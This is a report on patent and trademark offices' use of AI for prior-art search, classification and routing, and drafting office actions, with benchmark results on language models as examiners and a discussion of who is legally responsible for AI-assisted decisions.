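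Some trademark evidence is about the market, such as whether the same companies usually sell both ice cream makers and kitchen mixers. The USPTO's chief information officer said in September 2026 that the agency was looking at AI tools for finding trademark evidence, according to FedScoop's *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (2026). A person would still have to decide how much that evidence proves.

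### The Automated Search Pilot

Better search does not necessarily make examination faster. Lawyers writing on Mondaq point out that if AI finds more relevant patents, applicants may need extra rounds of amendment and argument. In October 2025 the USPTO began the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program (ASAP!), which moved part of this exchange ahead of examination. It sent applicants an AI-generated list of possible prior art while they could still change their claims at little cost.

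USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025) sets out the rules for giving applicants AI search results before examination. Only new utility applications qualified, and the applicant had to file a petition on the same day as the application and pay a fee. The AI tool used the application's classification, description, claims and abstract to search US and foreign patent documents. The USPTO sent the applicant a notice listing up to ten documents, ranked by relevance, before an examiner began work.

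The applicant does not have to reply. It can amend the claims, ask the USPTO to postpone the examination, or abandon the application and recover some fees. If the ice cream company received a list with the drum patent and the dough mixer patent, it might move the temperature sensor into claim 1 straight away and avoid a rejection. It would learn very little from a list of ten irrelevant patents, because the tool might have missed the important ones.

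The USPTO tells examiners to consider the ten documents in the same way as other documents in its search files. Examiners don't have to cite any of them unless they use one to reject a claim, and the list does not appear on the front of the granted patent. This affects continuing applications, which applicants file to pursue further claims based on an earlier application. According to the USPTO's *Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program*, examiners of these applications will not necessarily consider the ten documents unless the earlier examiner or the applicant formally cited them.

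The USPTO wanted at least 1,600 applications for its ASAP! Search pilot, with 200 in each technology center that examines utility applications. In March 2026 it doubled the target to 3,200 and waived the fee for petitions filed from 23 March. By 16 April it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). The 76 granted petitions were less than 5 percent of the original target. On 16 April the USPTO (2026) extended the deadline from 20 April to 1 June to gather more information about how well the pilot worked.

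IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* takes the low numbers as a sign that the quality of the results did not convince patent attorneys. The low numbers may have other causes. The fee was $450 until March, and applicants who missed the filing date could not join later. Some applicants also may not have wanted the notice, which lists potentially damaging patents, in a file that competitors can read once the application is published.

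The most specific complaint about quality is an anonymous reader comment under IPWatchdog's April report. The commenter claimed to be a patent attorney with one of the five petitions granted in Technology Center 3700, which handles mechanical inventions. The commenter wrote that three of the ten documents the tool found were loosely relevant at best and the other seven were not relevant at all. The tool's listed inputs did not include drawings, so a poor result in this field is plausible, but the comment is an unverified account of a single application. The later IPWatchdog article repeats the comment as community feedback, so it is not independent evidence.

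The pilot has closed, and the USPTO's page for it gives no results and no final count of applications. The agency planned to study how applicants used the notices and whether it could send them on a larger scale, but neither would show whether the lists contained the right documents. Outsiders could check that once the applications are public by comparing each list with the references the examiner later cited. The comparison would probably make the tool look slightly better than it is, since the examiner had access to the list before choosing references.

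### AI searches in the application file

Applicants outside the pilot can also find out how an examiner used AI. The USPTO puts a search history in each application file. When the examiner uses More Like This, the history identifies the anchor patent and the documents the tool returned. For Similarity Search, it includes the query and every document retrieved, along with any codes or passages the examiner emphasised, except where this would reveal confidential information. Under Hanlon's memo, it is improper for an examiner to note only that they used an AI tool, without the query.

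The DesignVision record is less complete. The examiner's notes identify which of the applicant's images were used in the search, and the search history lists the number of uploaded images, the filters and the results. The history omits the images themselves because an examiner may run searches for several confidential applications at once.

These records can help an applicant judge how thorough the search was, and may be even more useful to a competitor who wants to challenge the patent later. If document B is missing from the retrieved results, the AI search failed to find it. If the results include it but the examiner didn't cite it, the examiner may have read it and decided it was irrelevant, or may never have opened it. The competitor can't tell which happened, because the recording rules don't require examiners to note which results they read.

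## Automatic classification and routing of applications

A patent application at the USPTO receives technical codes before any examiner reads it. The codes come from the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which the USPTO and the EPO run together. They can help determine which examiner gets the application, and the USPTO's AI search tools use them as one of their inputs.

### How a classifier picks A23G 9/086

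A program that assigns CPC codes usually starts as a search tool does, by turning the text into a vector. For each code in the scheme, it then multiplies each number in the vector by the code's matching weight and adds the results and a constant to get a score, s. The program has learned these weights from applications that people had already classified. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), converts the score into an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the code is to apply.

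In the earlier example, the ice cream maker had the vector (0.8, 0.6), for cooling and mixing. Suppose the weights for A23G 9/086 are 4 and 3 with a constant of −3, and the weights for a dough mixer code are −2 and 4 with a constant of −1.5:

- A23G 9/086: (0.8 × 4) + (0.6 × 3) − 3 = 2.0, which converts to 0.88
- dough mixers: (0.8 × −2) + (0.6 × 4) − 1.5 = −0.7, which converts to 0.33

If the office accepts every code above 0.5, the application gets only the ice cream code, which is correct because the machine doesn't mix dough. But the patent with the reversing paddle is classified under dough mixers, and a cut-off of 0.3 would have suggested that the examiner look there. The lower cut-off would also have added more wrong codes to all the other applications, so someone has to choose which kind of error the office prefers.

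Some classifiers work down the tree instead, choosing section A, then A23, A23G, A23G 9/00 and finally A23G 9/086. If each of the five choices is right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the full code is right only about 77 percent of the time. Early mistakes do the most damage, because a program that first chooses section F, which includes refrigerators, can't reach A23G.

WIPO offers the public a classifier called IPCCAT. A user pastes in a text, such as an abstract, and gets a list of suggested codes from the International Patent Classification, the older and less detailed scheme on which the CPC builds. The user decides whether to adopt any of these codes, but an office could remove that human check by entering them in its files automatically.

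### The C* label

Some of an application's codes cover things it describes but does not claim, so that people searching for those things can find it. Suppose the ice cream company's application also describes a low-sugar mix that works well in the machine. A recipe code will help later examiners find that passage, but a recipe specialist should not examine the application, because it claims a rotating drum. The USPTO therefore adds a label, C* (pronounced "C-star"), to each code that represents something the claims cover. At least one code must have this label.

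USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications*, a chapter of its examination manual, describes a system that compares an application's codes with the technical areas assigned to each examiner. The system also takes into account the examiner's workload, the backlog in the field and whether the application continues an earlier one. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, the labelled codes also help determine how much time the examiner has for the case.

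The USPTO designed its AI tool to assign both the codes and the labels. It used only the labelling and halted the rest because of performance, technical and maintenance problems. In October 2022 it hired a contractor to build a better version, which it had not released by August 2024. In March 2025 the agency told the Inspector General that contractors, not AI, were still classifying applications. Three months later, *USPTO Hour* (Holcombe, Vidovich and colleagues, 2025) listed CPC auto-classification among the agency's current AI tools, but the slides don't show whether the tool assigned codes or only labels.

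It is also unclear how much the C* decides today. The USPTO began routing applications by CPC codes in October 2020. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification and Routing* (2023), it paused the change in August 2022 after some examiners complained that they were getting applications they weren't qualified to examine. The agency went back to routing by an older US scheme that it no longer updates for new technology. The manual's account of automated routing has a revision date of July 2022, just before the pause, but was still on the USPTO's website in 2026. According to the Inspector General's 2025 audit, the USPTO uses the C* for routing and timing, but USPTO officials told GAO that supervisors assign the work.

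### What one wrong label can do

Suppose the system is running as the manual describes, and the AI tool puts the C* on the recipe code but not on A23G 9/086. The application goes to an examiner who normally handles food compositions. She can read the claims well enough, but she has never had a reason to look through old appliance catalogues, and she doesn't know which neighbouring fields use reversing paddles. Her time is based on recipe cases, which may need more or fewer hours than machine cases. If they need fewer, she has less time to learn an unfamiliar field before she searches it.

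The examiner starts with the codes she knows and finds many documents about sugar. The AI search may still help her, because it also uses the description and claims. The search would be less effective if someone had left A23G 9/086 off the application altogether, because the tool would lose one of its inputs. Later examiners browsing that code would also not find the application after publication.

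The manual requires an examiner who thinks a C* label is wrong to file a form that lists each label to add or remove and explains each change. Her supervisor decides, and can consult a search and classification examiner, a technical expert with extra training in the classification scheme. If the supervisor agrees before the examiner has submitted her first office action, the system may send the application to someone else. If the supervisor disagrees, the examiner keeps it.

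Once the USPTO has sent the first office action, it generally won't remove a C*, because a new examiner would have to repeat work and the applicant would have to wait. As a result, an examiner who discovers halfway through that the case belonged elsewhere will probably finish it anyway.

The manual also requires primary examiners to review the codes personally, but USPTO's *Approach to classification in CPC* says this duty applies when an application is "passed to issue", meaning that the office has allowed it and is about to grant the patent. By then, the examiner has searched and decided, so the review helps future searchers find the patent but comes too late to give this application the right examiner. If the company abandons its application after a wrong rejection, the review never happens.

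Challenges can be poorly explained and slow to resolve. The Inspector General's 2023 audit examined 19,509 challenges covering 87,384 requested changes. Examiners gave no explanation for 8,580 of the changes, and supervisors turned down 5,899 without giving a reason. Seventeen applications had more than four challenges each, with an average of 399 days between the end of the first challenge and the end of the last. In some of these cases, reviewers removed a label and later restored it, or the reverse. The auditors deliberately chose groups of examiners with many challenges, so these figures don't describe the typical application, and even in this sample most applications had only one challenge. Since 2022, a supervisory classification expert has decided any fourth challenge, and the examiner can't file another.

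### Class ACT for trademarks

The USPTO has automated more of this work for trademarks. On 19 March 2026 it announced the Trademark Classification Agentic Codification Tool, or Class ACT, which prepares applications before an examining attorney sees them (USPTO, 2026). It assigns an international class of goods or services to applications that lack one. If the mark contains a picture, the tool also adds design search codes, which are six-digit numbers for what the picture shows. USPTO's *Guides, Manuals, and Resources* gives the example of a five-pointed star, which falls under celestial bodies and then under stars. The Bruin Churn logo would get a code for its bear.

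Class ACT also adds pseudo marks, which are alternative spellings that make an oddly spelled name easier to find. If it gives BREWIN CHURN the pseudo mark "Bruin Churn", a word search for "bruin" will find the record. If it adds "Brewing Churn" instead, an equally natural reading, the same search could miss the record, which is the most serious obstacle to the ice cream company's application.

The fourth part of the tool offers the applicant a draft description of the mark and a draft colour claim. A colour claim states that particular colours are a feature of the mark, so accepting one can limit the registration to those colours. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of a USPTO webinar, suggests that these drafts could sometimes remove the need to hire an attorney to file. The first person to check the draft may then be a business owner who doesn't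 know that the colour claim could narrow the company's rights.

USPTO officials reported at the 29 April webinar that Class ACT had processed over 67,000 filings. By July the figure was 250,000 applications, according to USPTO's *Head of the class*. The agency's launch announcement describes the tool's accuracy as high, but neither the announcement nor the July article gives an error rate or test results.

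Accounts of the human check differ slightly. IPWatchdog reports that examining attorneys review the output before it becomes operative. The USPTO says its staff still review the information, but that examining attorneys and the public get the benefits "almost instantly". Both accounts can be true if "operative" refers to the examination of that application. But the AI's codes already affect searches of the register before staff review them, which puts the human on the loop.

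The volume doesn't rule out a real review. Reviewing 67,000 filings at two minutes each would take about 2,200 hours, which roughly nine people working full time could have completed between the launch and the webinar.

There is a good case for letting the design codes take effect before staff review them. Before Class ACT, this preparation took about five months, and during that time a pending logo might have no design code. An imperfect code added within minutes is more useful to a company checking whether its logo is free than a perfect code added months later. The case depends on staff correcting mistakes soon afterwards and on searchers knowing that a recent code may be unreviewed.

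### Is classification safe to automate?

According to the article in IPWatchdog, Class ACT launched smoothly while the automated search pilot got a poor response. The article attributes this to classification being "a bounded, structured task with well-defined inputs and verifiable outputs", whereas prior art search needs judgement about the technology and the scope of the claims.

Classification is a good candidate for automation because its results are easier to check than those of a search. Each classification code has a written title that a second person can compare with the application fairly quickly, while nobody can quickly confirm that a search has missed nothing. Checking document codes is simpler still, and few people would want examiners to do it by hand. Holcombe and colleagues describe a tool that checks whether applicants have attached the right document code to each paper they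 file, and expected it to review about 18 million documents a year.

Human classifiers also make many errors. The USPTO allows its classification contractors an error rate of at most 10 percent. According to the Inspector General, its two contractors for new applications averaged 19 and 27 percent from March 2021 to December 2022, and both were close to 30 percent by the end of that period. Software with a 15 percent error rate would still exceed the USPTO's limit, but it would be more accurate than either contractor.

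But those figures also show that errors can go through even when an office can check for them. The USPTO measured the contractors' mistakes, knew the rates were too high and accepted the work because rejecting it would have delayed examination. Examiners then had to correct the codes. An office that replaces the contractors with software will face the same pressure to keep applications moving.

A lack of objections from examiners is weak evidence that routing is accurate. A USPTO official told the auditors that routing has succeeded when an examiner doesn't try to have the application moved. But challenging the routing can take longer than keeping the application. Some examiners may also not know that they have AI output to check, since only 56 percent of those who answered the Inspector General's survey knew that AI applied the C*.

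The examiner best placed to notice the routing mistake may also never see the application. Challenges from the examiners who do receive it tend to catch obvious mistakes but miss applications sent to a closely related field. The recipe specialist will probably object to a machine with a motor. An examiner of commercial freezers might well keep it because claim 1 looks close enough to the usual work, even though a specialist in ice cream makers would have known about the old catalogues.

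Reviewers removed some labels and then restored them, which suggests that the task is also less clearly defined than it looks. Even experts can disagree about what a claim covers, and the right C* depends on what it covers.

A C* doesn't settle whether an invention is new, and the examiner remains free to search under any code. But if the freezer examiner misses the 1998 catalogue and allows the claim, the C* has contributed to a wrong grant, even though the examiner's reasons don't mention it. A competitor can see the codes on the patent but not what another examiner would have found. No one knows how often this happens. Estimating it would require giving the same applications to examiners in neighbouring fields and comparing their searches.

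Measuring whether the labels are right is much easier. Classification experts could label a random sample of applications, including ones that nobody has challenged, without seeing the AI's choices. The USPTO knows its contractors' error rates because its experts already review samples of their work. For the AI's labels, an early planning document proposed that "less than X%" of documents should need a challenge, but the Inspector General found that the USPTO never replaced the X with a number.

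## AI that summarises applications and drafts decisions

An examiner can check a classification code by reading its title, but checking a drafted rejection takes much longer because it may run to several pages and depend on passages scattered through several patents. Patent offices are interested in drafting tools partly because much of this writing is routine.

### From a claim to a proposed rejection

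A drafting tool puts the application, the earlier patents and a set of instructions into a language model's input, and the model generates a reply. The work is easier to check if the tool divides it into steps and shows the result of each:

1. The model splits the claim into its separate features, called elements.
2. It proposes a meaning for each element. US examiners use the "broadest reasonable interpretation", the widest meaning that is still consistent with the application's description. A wider meaning brings in more prior art.
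3. For each element, it looks for a passage in the prior art that discloses the feature and records the paragraph number. The resulting table is called a claim chart.
4. It proposes a legal ground, which is lack of novelty if one document discloses every element, or obviousness if the draft has to combine several.
5. It writes this up as a rejection with citations.

The USPTO has similar plans. Snell & Wilmer report that officials at a webinar on 29 April 2026 described a tool that would provide claim interpretations, claim charts with exact citations, and suggested combinations of documents with a rationale for each. The tool would also work out the date that applies to an application, so that examiners don't reject claims over documents that became public too late. According to Mondaq, examiners would get editable drafts with source links and an indication of the tool's confidence.

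A rationale for combining documents is harder to verify than a date. A model given the claim can look for documents that together cover it, then write a plausible reason for combining them. Patent lawyers call this hindsight, and human examiners are prone to it too, since they also read the claim first. OBWB report an apparent surge in obviousness rejections that rely on five or more documents, and suspect that examiners are picking and combining documents from AI search results. They describe the evidence as anecdotal.

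The wording of the instructions also matters. Lawyers writing on Mondaq point out that a model may give quite different answers to "how can I reject this claim?" and "should I reject this claim?" If an office builds the first question into a button, every draft will lean towards rejection.

### A claim chart with one wrong row

Suppose the examiner of the ice cream maker application finds an old patent for a gelato machine. The model proposes to reject claim 1 because the gelato machine already has all three of its elements, and produces this chart:

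| Element of claim 1 | Passage the model cites | Does the gelato patent disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rotating drum | Paragraph 14: "vessel 12 turns about its long axis" | Yes |
| A cooling liquid sealed in the drum's wall | Paragraph 19: "the hollow wall holds a permanent charge of brine" | Yes |
| A scraper that reverses direction when the mixture stiffens | Paragraph 27: "blade 20 reverses to free mixture that has hardened" | No |

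(The model would supply only the first two columns.)

The third row looks as good as the others because its quotation from paragraph 27 is accurate and mentions both a reversing blade and hardened mixture. But according to paragraph 31, a timer reverses the blade every 90 seconds, even if the mixture is still liquid, whereas the ice cream company's scraper reverses when a sensor detects that the motor is straining. On that reading of the claim, the gelato machine lacks the third element, and the novelty rejection fails.

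To notice this, the examiner has to read past paragraph 27 to find out what controls the blade, and go back to the company's own description to see what "when the mixture stiffens" means. Following the link and confirming the quotation would not be enough.

An examiner could still defend the third row. A blade that reverses every 90 seconds will sometimes do so while the mixture is stiffening, and perhaps the broadest reasonable interpretation covers that. But the examiner should choose that interpretation knowingly, and nothing in the draft showed that there was a choice.

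Despite the mistake, the company may still not deserve a patent. The paddle in the dough mixer patent does respond to thickening, so the examiner could combine that patent with the gelato machine and reject the claim as obvious. The company would answer the novelty rejection by pointing to the timer, but it would answer the obviousness rejection by arguing that nobody designing a gelato machine would look at bakery equipment. If it receives the wrong rejection first, it may pay its attorney for an extra round of argument.

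An AI summary can make this kind of mistake harder to see. If the examiner first read a summary describing "an ice cream maker with a chilled drum and a reversing scraper", nothing in the third row of the chart would seem odd, because the summary is accurate but omits what triggers the scraper. The summary and the chart then appear to confirm each other, although the same model may have produced both and left out the same detail each time.

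### What the USPTO has allowed since 2023

In April 2023 Jamie Holcombe, then the USPTO's chief information officer, banned staff from using generative AI. He cited security concerns and the tendency of some tools to show "bias, unpredictability and malicious behavior", according to PYMNTS's *US Patent Office Bans In-House GenAI Use*, which drew on a November 2024 Wired report. National Law Review's *AI Usage by USPTO Employees* (2024) notes that the ban didn't cover other kinds of AI and that examiners could still use Similarity Search. eWeek reported that the agency also kept exploring generative AI in controlled settings.

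By June 2025 the agency was promoting a chatbot called Scout. Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025) described the agency as going "all-in" on generative AI after a "rough and rocky" journey. Scout lets the user choose among models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to OBWB. It can summarise an application, look for unclear or unsupported claims, make recommendations based on the examination manual, and analyse software code. In 2026, OBWB reported that most of these functions were open to administrative staff but not yet to examiners.

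Between July and September 2025, the USPTO gave supervisory patent examiners an approved generative AI tool to test whether it improved quality and saved time. At the April 2026 webinar, officials said that ordinary patent examiners still could not use generative AI for official examination.

They planned to spend the next 12 months on small pilots, which examiners would design and run in isolated environments. The first would cover claim interpretation, summaries, claim charts and whether an invention is eligible for a patent. Barry Schindler, then deputy commissioner for patents, promised to deploy only tools that demonstrably help examiners produce "clearer, faster, and more defensible work".

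Snell & Wilmer report four conditions described as "not negotiable": examiners remain the authors and make the final decision, every AI suggestion is traceable to specific sources, the tool runs in a secure environment, and the system is explainable and auditable. These conditions would rule out an invented citation, but the third row of the gelato chart meets the traceability condition because it points to a real paragraph, even though that paragraph doesn't prove the point.

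The USPTO's planned measures of success have a similar gap. They include time saved on routine assembly, the clarity of first office actions, examiners' satisfaction, and changes in how often applicants file further papers after a final rejection or request continued examination. Fewer requests for continued examination could mean that office actions have become clearer, or that examiners are allowing claims they should reject, since applicants whose claims are allowed have no reason to ask for more examination. Having experts check a sample of drafts against the full text of the cited documents would help to distinguish between these explanations.

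In April 2026 the USPTO issued a joke press release for the McConaughey Agentic Tasking Technology Helping Examiner Workload, or MATTHEW, which would supposedly settle close questions of patent eligibility. According to the release, the agency's director was also suspending all the applicable case law. OBWB identify it as satire about Matthew McConaughey's trademark troubles and the state of eligibility law.

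By 23 September 2026, Scout had over 7,000 daily and weekly users, according to FedScoop's account of a talk by Deborah Stephens, the chief information officer. That figure covers the whole agency and doesn't show how many users are patent examiners. She also mentioned more than 100,000 application summaries, which came from a separate plug-in for patent examiners and equal about a fifth of the new applications the USPTO received in fiscal year 2024.

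### What examiners may use now

Patent examiners can read AI summaries of applications. Stephens listed drafting office actions, for both patents and trademarks, among the future capabilities the agency was looking at, so patent examiners had no official drafting tool in September.

It is less clear whether examiners may use Scout itself in official examination. FedScoop's *USPTO's Robert Hayes highlights rapid gains from AI tools* reports that Hayes, then acting chief AI officer, included Scout among the tools that the patent side was deploying and stressed that a human stays in the loop. But the patent side includes supervisors and administrative staff as well as examiners, and neither Hayes nor Stephens is reported to have said that the April restriction had ended.

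The summaries suggest that the restriction has at least loosened, unless the USPTO regards reading a summary as preparation rather than official examination. That distinction would be hard to maintain in practice, because an examiner who first learns what an invention is from a summary will probably search with that description in mind.

On 1 July 2026 the USPTO opened Scout, a general chatbot, to every trademark unit, including examining attorneys, after a small group of those attorneys had tried it. Scout can search the web, summarise information, research topics and draft "selectable content for general audiences", a description that doesn't obviously cover a refusal letter. For patent examiners, only access to summaries has been confirmed.

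An examining attorney working on the Bruin Churn logo might ask Scout whether the same companies sell both ice cream makers and kitchen mixers. Scout's response might be yes, with links to five websites. The attorney would still have to open them, because some may belong to shops that stock hundreds of unrelated brands. A shop like that selling both machines is much weaker evidence that the goods are related than a manufacturer selling both under one name.

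### Agents for patent examiners

The USPTO next plans to give patent examiners AI agents. On 21 October, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) quoted Schindler, by then acting commissioner for patents, as saying that agents could shorten the review process to one year "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations". An opinion article, Legal 500's *The Patent Office Is About To Take Away Your Most Valuable Free Option* (2026), gives the current wait as up to five years and says the agents would take over routine work. Its author doubts that the office will reach one year for all applications.

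An agent would make more choices than a drafting tool before the examiner sees anything. A drafting tool can work from documents the examiner has selected, while an agent might do its own search. The claim chart would then show only the documents the agent kept. To review the work properly, the examiner would need a record of what the agent searched for, opened and rejected, and enough time to read it.

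The telephone calls could be a useful check. If the company's attorney asks where the gelato patent describes a blade that responds to stiffness, an examiner who checked only the quotation before adopting the draft will have to look for it in the patent.

However, examiners may not have much time for this. A November 2026 audit, GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, found that the patent office was requiring examiners to review more applications and had cut their training, while expanding AI search. The backlog of unexamined applications fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision rose by 11 percent. More examiners are also leaving: attrition was 2.9 percent in fiscal year 2020 and had reached 7.6 percent five years later.

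If an AI agent saves an examiner two hours on a case, the agency can let the examiner use that time to read the cited patents, or it can assign another application. Pressure to reduce the backlog makes another application more likely. Newer examiners with less training are also less likely to question details such as whether a timer controls the blade.

### Testing models as examiners

*PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, for whether language models can write office actions. It contains the examination records of 480 recent US patents across all eight broad fields of technology. The records hold 1,075 office actions, including 479 allowances, 435 non-final rejections and 152 final rejections. The average patent had 8.6 cited references.

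The researchers asked ten models to write the examiner's office action under three conditions. In the first, the model had the claims but no prior art. In the second, it also had the documents that the examiner and applicant had cited. In the third, it had some of those documents mixed with the results of a word-matching search, and had to work out which were relevant. In a separate task, the models wrote an applicant's reply to a real office action.

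Models often chose a different outcome from the examiner's. The best result in each condition was:

| What the model received | Best model | Outcomes matching the examiner's |
|---|---|---|
| Claims without prior art | GPT-5-mini | 51.4% |
| Claims and the documents cited in the real case | GPT-5-mini | 50.0% |
| Claims and a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.8% |

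A program that always answered "allow" would have matched about 45 percent of the office actions in the collection. GPT-5-mini also did no better with the right documents than with none, which suggests that its decisions depended little on what the documents disclosed.

The models rejected applications too often. When an examiner had allowed an application, the models frequently invented conflicts with the prior art. They raised many obviousness objections that the examiner had not made, but missed only 7.6 percent of those the examiner had made. They missed 40.3 percent of the examiner's novelty objections. When given no documents to work from, they often made up citations.

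The drafts' writing was much better than their reasoning. Another language model graded them from 1 to 10, and when GPT-5-mini had the correct documents, its drafts scored 7.84 for legal style and 7.77 for clarity, but only 3.07 for soundness, which covers both the technical and the legal reasoning. Because a machine grader may be unreliable, Wang and colleagues also had three human experts grade a sample. The correlation between the machine's scores and the experts' was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement, close to the correlation of 0.73 among the experts themselves.

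Models were much better at arguing for the applicant. GPT-5-mini scored 8.71 for soundness and answered 90.5 percent of the examiner's points. Replying to an objection is easier in one respect, because the examiner has already found the disputed feature and the relevant document.

Wang and colleagues conclude that current models "remain insufficient as independent systems for patent examination". Their results support this for the models they tested, most of which were small or inexpensive. They included GPT-5-mini but not the full GPT-5, and no Claude models. In the later *Novel or Not?* test, which used newer models including Claude Opus 5, one agent matched 87.6 percent of examiners' decisions. The results aren't directly comparable, because *Novel or Not?* covered only first office actions, where a model that rejects too readily will do well.

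Both tests have limits that newer models won't remove. They treat the examiner's decision as correct, although examiners make mistakes. Every application in *PatRe* became a patent, so the records include none that the applicant abandoned after a rejection. Neither test had examiners work from an AI draft, which is how the USPTO plans to use the technology. A good examiner might save some typing even with a model that performs badly alone, and a hurried one might miss a mistake in a strong model's draft.

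### Reviewing a judgement instead of forming one

An examiner forming a judgement about the gelato patent reads it with open questions, such as what makes the blade reverse, and finds paragraph 31 by looking for the answer. When reviewing a draft, the examiner instead checks whether paragraph 27 supports the third row, and follows the link to that paragraph. The same examiner might therefore reach different conclusions because they read different parts of the patent.

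A draft also includes several choices that the examiner would otherwise make, such as what "when the mixture stiffens" means, which document to start from and which legal ground to use. It usually leaves out the alternatives. To review the draft properly, the examiner has to think of them, which is much of the work that the draft was supposed to save.

The effect is probably strongest for obviousness. An examiner who has read a fluent explanation of why a gelato engineer would borrow from a dough mixer may struggle to tell whether the idea would have seemed natural without the explanation. Examiner C, who adopted a model's draft after checking its quotations, was in this position.

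Review is useful because a fresh reader can see mistakes that the author has stopped noticing. But when a primary examiner reviews an assistant examiner's draft, another person has already formed a view, whereas the reviewer of a model's draft may be the first person to consider the question.

In the EPO's examining divisions, three examiners share each decision, which offers a way to deal with this. If the first member adopts a model's draft without working through the case, and the other two then review that recommendation, all three could sign the decision without any of them having formed an independent view of the gelato machine. If one of the other two reads the application and the cited patents before seeing the draft, the division has an independent judgement to compare with it. A US primary examiner who works alone has no colleague to do this.

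An office could also reverse the order, so that the examiner writes the rejection first and the model then writes the applicant's best reply. This would use the models for the task they did better in *PatRe*, and the examiner would have formed a view before seeing any AI text. For the gelato patent, a good reply would point out the timer before the office action went to the company. The model could also write a persuasive reply that was wrong, but the examiner would have read the documents and be better able to tell. The examiner would still have to write the first draft, so the office would save less time than it hopes to save with the tools it is planning.

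## Who is legally responsible for a decision made with AI help

Examiner B allowed a patent on a machine that was on sale in 1998, because the AI search list he relied on didn't lead him to the old appliance catalogue. Whether B is responsible for that mistake depends on which of four questions someone is asking:

1. Authority: whose decision is it in law?
2. Reasons: who has to explain it?
3. Discipline: who can lose pay, rank or a job over it?
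4. Compensation: who pays the people it harmed?

### Authority to decide

US patent law gives the decision to the Director of the USPTO. Under section 131 of Title 35, the Director "shall cause an examination to be made" and must issue the patent if the applicant is found to be entitled to one. No Director could read half a million applications a year, so the agency delegates the work and authorizes primary examiners to sign decisions. The search tool has no such authority, so B's allowance has the same legal status as if he had searched by hand and missed the catalogue himself.

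The words "cause an examination to be made" don't specify who or what must examine the application, so someone could argue that Congress allowed a program to do it. The USPTO's regulation is more restrictive because it requires "the examiner" to study the application and investigate the prior art, but the agency can change that regulation without new legislation from Congress.

Section 12 of the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, requires the USPTO Director to refer each application to "the examiner in charge of the registration of marks". If the applicant isn't entitled to registration, the examiner must notify the applicant and give the reasons. An AI agent that sent out refusals by itself would be hard to reconcile with that wording.

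At the EPO, Article 18 of the European Patent Convention makes the examining division responsible for the application. Rule 113 of the convention's regulations requires each decision or letter to include the signature and name of the employee responsible. A seal can replace the signature if the employee produced the document on a computer. If a computer produced it automatically, the EPO may leave out the name as well.

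That last exception suits a reminder about an unpaid fee. It affects what appears on the document but does not let the computer decide, so a refusal that no division had considered would still breach Article 18. An applicant who could prove that a division had adopted an AI draft without reading it might rely on T 714/92, where nothing showed that one of the named examiners had agreed to the decision, but proof that the draft went unread would be very hard to get.

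In India, the Controller decides an application after receiving the examiner's report. Indian courts expect such an official to judge the case independently. In *Gullapalli Nageswara Rao* (1959), the Supreme Court of India objected to a procedure in which one official heard the parties and another decided, because it made the hearing an empty formality. IP India, the country's patent office, applied a similar principle to AI in August 2026, when it told examiners and Controllers that using AI doesn't reduce or transfer their responsibility.

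### The duty to give reasons

Under section 132 of the US patent statute, the Director must notify an applicant of a rejection, "stating the reasons", and supply information that helps the applicant judge whether to continue. Article 113 of the European Patent Convention gives parties a right to be heard, so the EPO may base a decision only on grounds or evidence that they have had a chance to comment on.

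Suppose an EPO examiner reads in a language model's output that engineers often borrow parts from dough mixers, and the division relies on this to refuse the company's application for the ice cream maker. If the point first appears in the refusal, the company never had a chance to answer it and can appeal for that reason. If the division raised the point in an earlier letter, the company could have disputed it then without knowing that it came from a language model.

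Indian courts also look closely at the reasons for a decision. In *Agriboard International* (2022), the Delhi High Court required a Controller who refuses a patent for lack of inventive step to discuss the earlier invention, the applicant's invention, and how the earlier one would have led a skilled person to the applicant's. A Controller might meet this requirement by pasting in a well-argued discussion from an AI model, but not by pasting in only the model's conclusion.

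AI mistakes are easier to correct in court when the decision contains something the affected person can check. In *KMG Wires* (2025), the Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment in which the officer had relied on nonexistent judgments, and warned officials to verify AI output. The assessment cited the judgments, so the taxpayer's lawyers could look for them. They would have found it much harder to challenge a plausible assessment by arguing that the officer hadn't thought about it.

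B didn't explain any of this. He allowed the claim, and US examiners don't have to give reasons for an allowance, so he didn't have to say why he thought there was no closer document.

### Discipline

Only B's employer is likely to discipline him. A primary examiner is personally accountable for the applications he allows, and a supervisor who concluded that B had searched carelessly could lower his performance rating.

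But the supervisor would first have to discover the mistake. Even if supervisors checked B's file as part of their sample, it would look normal, because he ran and recorded the required AI search and read the top 20 results. A reviewer would have to search again somewhere else to find the 1998 catalogue.

Whether B deserves discipline depends on what he could have known. If the office had warned examiners that the tool reads scanned pages badly, he had good reason to look for old catalogues of household appliances. If the office gave no warning and gave him time for only one search, more of the fault belongs to the managers who chose the tool and set the timetable.

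### Compensation for harm

B's mistake could cost the ice cream company's competitors a lot in legal fees, which they probably can't recover from the patent office. Section 20 of Australia's *Patents Act 1990* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) exempts the government, the Commissioner of Patents and the office's employees from liability for acts done under it. India's Patents Act has a similar rule.

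In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some harm its employees carelessly cause, and generally protects the employees from being sued personally. The Act excludes claims about how officials use their discretion, and this exclusion probably covers most judgements about whether an invention deserves a patent.

European law is more open to claims, at least in principle. The European Patent Convention applies German law to damage that EPO employees cause in the course of their duties, although a claimant may have to overcome the organisation's immunity from national courts. EU law requires EUIPO to compensate for damage that its departments and staff cause. In both cases the claimant would have to show that the mistake caused a measurable loss, and an applicant whose patent was wrongly refused can rarely prove what it would have earned.

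US law offers one partial remedy for a wrong refusal. If the applicant wins an appeal, the time the appeal took can be added to the patent's term. The extra time is much more useful for a drug that will still sell in 20 years than for a kitchen gadget that competitors copied during the appeal.

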